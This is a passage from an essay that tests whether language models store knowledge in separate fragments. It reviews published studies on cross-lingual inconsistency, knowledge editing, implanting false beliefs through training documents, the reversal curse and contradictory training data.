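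The same weights therefore gave opposite answers to the same question, as Isolation would allow. But Isolation is supposed to appear when the change of context is irrelevant, and these conversations were about the topics the model was asked about. The conversations supplied the new answers, as the altered form did in the choice-blindness experiments. Lampinen and colleagues think the model takes on whatever role the conversation suggests. Stories that were plainly science fiction had a much weaker effect, which fits this explanation.

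### Disabling what one question uses

To test for redundancy, researchers would instead remove a representation and look for another. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) came close to this in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, which studied two models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model has about 6,000 "experts", which are blocks of weights, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Bandarkar and colleagues asked difficult questions in up to 42 languages, such as which species people usually associate with the first stone tools (*Homo habilis*). The models typically got a question right in some languages and wrong in others. For each question, the researchers identified up to 25 experts that were more active when the answer was right, disabled them and asked again.

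| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Correct answers lost after disabling random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Questions then wrong in every language | 69 of 381 | 38 of 325 |

Disabling a handful of experts did a lot of damage, but it rarely removed a fact from every language. Facts that a model had known in more than 80% of the languages were the hardest to remove. Disabling experts also turned some wrong answers into right ones, slightly more often than chance variation would explain. Bandarkar and colleagues infer that models have redundant pathways to the same answer.

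A redundant pathway could be a second copy of the fact or a second route to a single copy. Bandarkar and colleagues warn that their experts may help retrieve a fact without storing it. They also looked for experts that the successful languages had in common, but under Redundancy, each language should depend on something of its own. A better test would be to find what the model uses for *Homo habilis* in English and what it uses in Bengali, then disable each separately. If there are two copies, disabling the one used in either language should leave the fact available in the other.

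Other research they cite supports a single store for most facts. On this view, errors arise mainly in a model's first layers, where it converts a question into a form that doesn't depend on language, and in its last layers, where it converts the answer back. There are many exceptions, especially among less common facts. A model may have one representation of where Paris is and several of an obscure fact that it encountered in a few unconnected places.

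Language also seems to matter more than wording. Bandarkar and colleagues asked GLM-4.5-Air 250 questions in 11 English versions each, and it answered 76 of the questions correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. Across 31 languages, it did this for 158 questions. The comparison isn't exact, because more versions give a model more chances to make a mistake, but a theory of fragments in models would do better to start with languages than with paraphrases.

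*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a middle position between one store and many. According to its "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", a trained network is often a patchwork of partly overlapping structures, each reliable within some domain, because training rewards anything that improves prediction and does not push the network to organise itself cleanly. If the structures overlap, disabling one would damage its neighbours without removing them, which is roughly what Bandarkar and colleagues found. But Isolation requires fragments to be independently accessible, and structures that overlap this much would not be.

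### Learned together, available together

If a document is to a model what Bar Bert is to a person, facts from one document should become available together, and a search should start with something like the document's heading.

Models can also reach a fact in other ways. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested models by giving them the first token of the answer along with the question. The largest Gemma 3 model's accuracy rose from 83% to 92% on a set of trivia questions, and the largest Llama model's rose from 54% to 70% on a harder set. This is like recalling the capital of Oregon from the letters "Sal", and it doesn't fit a search that looks only at headings. Some of the gain must come from better guessing, though, since a first token rules out most wrong answers even for a model that never learned the right one.

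Related facts also help models recall answers. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that models can produce answers they would otherwise almost never give if they write out some reasoning first. One reason is that stating facts on the same topic makes the correct answer more likely, although stating false ones makes it less likely. This could be a fragment opening, but only if the fragment has a topic as its heading, like the warbler fragment. A single store in which related facts act as reminders would produce the same result.

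An earlier experiment is more like the café example. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught a model with 8 billion weights pairs of invented facts that together imply a third. A made-up example of such a pair is that Rosa works for Dunmore and that Dunmore is in Turku. They then asked questions like "Which city is Rosa's employer in?" without letting the model write down any steps. The model failed completely when the two facts had been in separate training documents, but sometimes succeeded when they had been in the same one. We would expect this kind of failure if each document had its own fragment.

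A simpler possibility is that training links "Rosa" and "Turku" directly when they occur in the same document, so the model never has to combine two facts. The facts also shared a subject, Dunmore, whereas the contents of the Bar Bert fragment needn't have anything in common.

Using unrelated facts would help, but it wouldn't be enough. Suppose a document mentions Rosa's job and later the price of tea, and the model recalls the price more easily after a reminder of the job. Training teaches a model to predict later text from earlier text, so the job would be a good cue for the price even if the model kept everything in a single store. Testing whether the reminder also works backwards would be more informative. Howe and Wingate mention the reversal curse, a well-known failure in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't produce "B is A", much like Jack's trouble with apartment 2H. If reminders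 in a model work only forwards, mentioning the price of tea should do little to bring back Rosa's job. If the model has a fragment for the document that opens as a unit, either fact should bring back the other.

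## Does correcting a language model in one context correct it in others?

Revision should be a better test of separate stores than recall in models, as it is in people. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's claims about revision become predictions about training, since training is what changes a model's weights:

- **Locality:** if developers correct a fact by training the model in one setting, the old fact survives in other settings.
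- **Inconsistency:** contradictory facts that the model learned in different settings both stay in the weights, unless the model uses them together.
- **Merge:** bringing both facts into one text leads to a lasting repair.
- **Multiple Resistance:** the hardest facts to change are those the model learned in the most settings.

### One wrong date

Suppose a model has learned that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, when the correct year is 1889. Its developers train it on English questions and answers with the right year until it answers such questions correctly. Then they ask it in Hindi when the tower opened. They also ask it, in English, to write a story in which a girl reads the date on a newspaper on the tower's opening day, and to solve a maths problem about how old the tower was in 1939.

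| If the model has | Hindi question | English story | English calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store, which the correction revised | 1889 | 1889 | 50 |
| A fragment for each language | 1899 | 1889 | 50 |
| A fragment for each format | 1889 | 1899 | 40 |
| One revised store, but poor arithmetic | 1889 | 1889 | Often neither 40 nor 50 |
| A change only to its answers to English questions | 1899 | 1899 | 40 |

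The calculation is useful because different failures produce different wrong answers. A model that answers 40 has used the old date, while one that answers 63 has probably got the sum wrong. The developers can check the model's arithmetic by putting the correct date in the question. They should also try every request before making the correction, because a model that never knew the tower's date in Hindi has no old belief to keep in that language.

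A model with a separate fragment for every combination of language and format would also match the last row. To distinguish it from a model whose edit changed only the output, the developers can ask another English question whose answer follows from the new date, such as whether the tower opened before 1895. Locality confines a correction to one fragment, but the model should be able to reason from it within that fragment. If the model gives the date as "1889" but answers "no" to the second question, a closed fragment doesn't explain the inconsistency.

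A single store that kept both dates could produce almost any of these patterns, depending on which date each request retrieved. The developers would therefore need to correct many unrelated facts and see whether the corrections all stopped at the same boundaries.

### Why a conversation can't repair the weights

Merge needs a process that changes stored information, and a language model has no such process while it answers. If a user points out that the tower opened in 1889, the model may use that date for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change, and the next user gets 1899. Some assistants save notes and add them to a user's later conversations. A note can make the correction last for that user, but it adds a record rather than changing the weights, which still produce 1899 whenever the note is missing. For anything like Merge to happen, developers would have to train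 the model on the conversation afterwards.

Models are unreliable even at temporary correction within a single context. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, collected 5,781 examples in which pieces of supplied information conflict, some openly and some only after several steps of reasoning. The seven models they tested did not reliably resolve the conflicts.

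Conversations can nevertheless change a model's answers a lot. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts about politics.

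Geng and colleagues define a change of belief as a difference between a model's answers with and without the added text. The weights were the same both times, so the results don't show whether a correction to the weights would spread. The added text also contained arguments about the questions, so the change of context was relevant. But the results do suggest that changes in what a model says needn't match changes in what it does. When the models had to choose an action that implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant, debate changed Claude's choices 40.0% of the time, more often than its statements, and GPT-5's choices 40.6% of the time, less often than its statements.

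A model can even act as though a fact were in its weights when it is only in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a line stating the fact. They then put a new false fact in the prompt. The original model nearly always attributed such facts to the prompt and used them as its own knowledge in only 9% of answers to simple questions. After training on 10,000 other facts, the model did so in 86% of answers. For most kinds of fact, it also worked out consequences nearly as often as models trained on the fact itself, although it abandoned the fact more easily when a user objected. To find out whether a correction is in the weights, developers therefore have to test the model in a new conversation that doesn't mention the correction.

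### Edits that stay in one language

Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact by making a small, calculated adjustment to the weights. The usual methods treat part of a layer as a lookup table. The words "Eiffel Tower" produce a list of numbers called a key, k, and the weights W turn it into another list, Wk, which contains the answer. The editor adjusts W so that the key from the English words leads to the new answer.

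The same adjustment acts on keys from other languages, but it may have little effect on them. If r₁ is the change an edit makes at the English key, then in a method called ROME the change at the Hindi key is αr₁, where α depends on how similar the two keys are. If r₂ is the change needed to correct the Hindi answer, the edit misses by

r₂ − αr₁.

Suppose the editor makes the change r₁ = (10, 0) in English, and Hindi needs the change r₂ = (3, 9). With α = 0.05, Hindi gets a change of (0.5, 0), which misses by (2.5, 9). The best possible value, α = 0.3, still leaves an error of (0, 9), because part of the change Hindi needs is at right angles to the English change.

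In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found both problems in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. α peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu, and much of the change needed for other languages was at right angles to the change for English. The table shows how often the model rated the new answer as more likely than the original after edits made only in English.

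| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97% | 90% | 59% | 54% | 58% |
| ROME | 51% | 73% | 50% | 47% | 34% |

AlphaEdit's scores look like Locality with some edits spreading between fragments, though part of its 59% in Hindi may reflect new answers that the model already favored. ROME's edits scored higher in German than in English, the language in which the researchers made them. Edits can hardly spread to German better than they work in English, so the model had presumably rated some of the new answers likelier than the old ones in German before the edits.

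In *CLM-Bench* (2026), Hu, Zhou and Xiao wrote roughly 1,000 false facts about subjects important in Chinese culture and edited them into several models. The table below gives the accuracy of a Llama model after 1,000 simultaneous edits with a method called MEMIT.

| Language of the edits | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
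| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

MEMIT's edits probably carried over very little between English and Chinese, in either direction. Another method, PMET, scored 42–43% in Chinese and about 20% in English whichever language Hu and colleagues used for the edits. PMET seems to have had almost no effect, so those are probably close to the scores of an unedited model, which can score above zero because the measure gives credit for individual matching tokens. MEMIT's 44.4% in Chinese after English edits is only slightly higher.

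Hu and colleagues also changed one fact to a different answer in each of the two languages, and the model then gave the answer that matched the language, as Inconsistency allows. When they edited in both languages at once, the resulting change was almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes, so making the edits together did not unite them.

These experiments show that English and Chinese questions reach the edited layer with different keys, but not that the model had two copies of the original fact. An editing method can add an entry for the English key wherever the fact itself is stored, and that entry may override the original without erasing it. Verma and colleagues similarly warn that the layer these methods edit isn't necessarily where a fact is stored. The results also depend on the method. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through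 Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that facts edited in one language with LangEdit, the method it introduces, can carry over to other languages.

### Consequences the model doesn't draw

A correction can fail to spread even within one language and format. Researchers often test this with a set of questions called RippleEdits. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of changing who the musician Prince's sibling is. *SUIT* (2025) reports AlphaEdit's results on 100 edits of this type.

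| What the question requires | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising another name for Prince | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | 100% |
| Knowing something about the new sibling | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 48% |
| Drawing a logical consequence | Who is the new sibling's brother? | 21% |
| Starting from something else | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0% |

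The other two methods in the comparison also scored zero on the last kind of question. Fragments for languages or formats can't explain this, because all the questions are plain English questions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could suppose that the model has a fragment headed "Paisley Park Records", but that fragment would need its own copy of the information about Prince's sibling, which seems unlikely. More likely, the edit takes effect when the text contains Prince's name, so it changed the answers to some questions without changing what the model can infer.

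Poor inference and missing knowledge also help explain why correcting a model in one context can fail to correct it in others. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) tested a model with one billion weights, separating questions whose answers appear in the new fact from questions whose answers the fact only implies.

| | Answer in the new fact | Answer only implied |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the fact | 11.6% | 9.2% |
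| After training on the fact | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| With the fact in front of the question | 36.7% | 22.4% |

In the last row, the new fact was in the text given to the model, so the model didn't need to retrieve it from any store. It still missed more than three-quarters of the implied answers. Liu and colleagues point out that many of these questions also need obscure background knowledge. A model with no information about Keir Starmer's siblings can't name the siblings of Britain's prime minister, even if it has learned that Starmer holds the office.

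This doesn't explain the difference between 7.8% and 22.4%. On some questions, the model could draw the conclusion when it read the fact but not when it had learned it through training. This looks more like a failure of access, although the training may also have taught the model little more than the wording of the fact.

Liu and colleagues then trained a second network to adjust the weight changes made in training so that the model would also get implied answers right. This raised its score on implied answers from 9.2% to 22.4%, the same as when it read the fact. On a new set of questions about well-known people and places, the method scored 64.0% when the second network had seen the entities and relations in its own training, but only 17.7% in the hardest test with unfamiliar ones. So a correction to the weights can spread, at least in some areas, if the editing method is designed to make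 it spread. It is therefore risky to infer from a failed edit that the model's original knowledge was fragmented.

### Training on many kinds of document

Developers can also train a model on invented documents written as if a false claim were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For each claim, they used about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

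The trained models usually applied what they had learned, even though writing code is very different from continuing a news article. The exceptions were the least plausible facts. AlphaEdit's changes spread poorly, and making many more edits for each claim didn't reliably help. If a model had a separate store for each kind of task, documents about baking shouldn't have corrected the store it uses for programming ovens. The trained models' results therefore count against very small fragments, but not against larger ones, such as a fragment for each language.

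The variety of training documents mattered more than Slocum and colleagues' main result suggests. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different kinds there were, down to paraphrases of a single text. Variety made little difference on direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on indirect ones. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that varied documents correct more copies of a belief, as practising in new settings may do for clients in therapy. But varied documents also state more of a fact's consequences and connect it with more reminders, which would help even a model with a single store. To separate these explanations, researchers could leave out every document about one topic, for example insurance, and then ask about a bakery's insurance. If each copy has to be corrected separately, the model should still use 350°F when it answers.

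One result closely resembles Inconsistency. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it actually follows an inverse square law) used the false law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text containing that law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false. The weights must still have contained the correct law, or at least enough of it to recognise the mistake. But the two requests weren't equivalent, because asking what is wrong with a text suggests that something is. A single store containing both laws would also explain the result if physics problems retrieved the false law and requests for criticism retrieved the correct one.

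Reasoning for longer didn't usually remove the false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues had another model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, and none of their four ways of extending its reasoning consistently helped. In one answer about cakes, the model mentioned both temperatures and acknowledged that 350°F was common advice. Both beliefs were in use together, as Merge requires, but the model still chose the false one, 450°F. Training the model on its own reasoning would probably have made the mistake harder to remove.

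The same experiments provide indirect evidence about Multiple Resistance. The more probable the original model rated a false fact, the more successfully the training implanted it. This probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. The correct law of gravity was hard to dislodge, which Multiple Resistance would predict because a model will have come across the law in textbooks, forums and computer code. But the model will also have come across it more often in total. Giving it up would also require changes to many other beliefs about physics, so the Web's Conservatism predicts the same result.

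To isolate the effect of the settings in which a model learns a fact, researchers could teach it invented facts, repeating each one 100 times. Half the facts would appear only in encyclopaedia articles, and the other half would be spread over ten formats, including encyclopaedia articles. The researchers would then correct all the facts in encyclopaedia articles only. If the model stores separate copies of a fact it learns in different formats, the old versions should survive in the other nine formats more often for the facts that were spread over all ten.

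### Facts learned in one direction

Correcting the tower's date may not even correct the model's answer to the reverse question, "What opened in Paris in 1889?" Lukas Berglund and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. For example, a model might learn that Daphne Barrington, a fictional person, directed *A Journey Through Time* but be unable to name the film's director.

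Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, confirmed that ordinary training leaves models with close to 0% accuracy on reversed facts. Models use facts much more flexibly when they read them in the current text, so an inability to draw the inference isn't the main cause. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the problem to word order in training instead of a failure to understand inverse relations. Training on both orders largely removes it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, learning only the forward direction leaves the weights for the reverse direction at zero. On this account, the model never stored the reverse fact, so the fact isn't in a closed fragment.

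Models do learn reversed facts if they are trained to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Trained this way, an older model, BERT, correctly answered 86% of reversed questions about invented celebrities, and a Gemma model trained with a variant of the method answered 45%. Both scored zero when Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the celebrities' names in training.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations for each fact and its reverse. The activations were far apart, and in the Gemma model a probe couldn't distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two unrelated facts. They conclude that the models probably have two entries for one fact. This would be a kind of Redundancy in which the entries are for different directions of the fact rather than different settings. But as with the probes for truth, they measured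 the activations just before the answer, where we would expect some difference even if both answers came from the same entry. Editing the fact in only one direction would be a better test. If there are two entries, the model could learn that somebody else directed the film and still name the film when asked what Daphne Barrington directed.

### Two biographies of one person

Models also acquire contradictions from their training data. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four models with one to four billion weights on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that differed in one detail, such as the university they attended. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on just one biography of each person.

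In GPT-2 XL, the two versions of the model grew more confident of an answer at the same rate until about layer 40 of 48. After that, the version with conflicting biographies became less confident, while the other kept growing more confident. The other three models showed the same pattern. Pham and colleagues could often change which university a model named by copying in activations from the version without conflicts. At the most effective layer, this worked for 21–67% of the invented conflicts, depending on the model, but for only 14–43% of conflicts about real subjects. They found no single mechanism for handling conflicts and suggest that distinct circuits may encode the competing facts.

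So contradictory facts do persist in the weights. But Inconsistency also says that a contradiction within one fragment sets off a revision, and nothing like that seems to have happened. The conflicting biographies were in the same style and language, with no difference in setting to keep them apart. Both universities also competed when the model answered a single question, whereas separate fragments are supposed to let one belief guide an answer while the other stays inactive. A single store that keeps both answers fits this better. (The contradiction isn't strict, since a person can attend two universities.)

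According to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), models trained on contradictory answers to a question tend to prefer the correct one, perhaps because unsystematic errors are harder to predict. The paper suggests that this preference might disappear when the false answers form a coherent system. Such a preference would give training a weak tendency to settle conflicts between documents, which Locality wouldn't lead us to expect, but a model that prefers one answer may still store the other.

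Retraining can help show whether a model has lost an answer or only stopped giving it. Suppose developers train a model, in both English and Hindi, to stop giving the opening dates of 1,000 buildings, and then teach it half of the dates again in Hindi. If the other 500 dates also return, the model must have had them all along. If they return in English as well as Hindi, the same thing was blocking them in both languages, which would be surprising if each language had its own store of dates. If they return only in Hindi, the model could have two stores, or one store that it reaches by a different route from each language.
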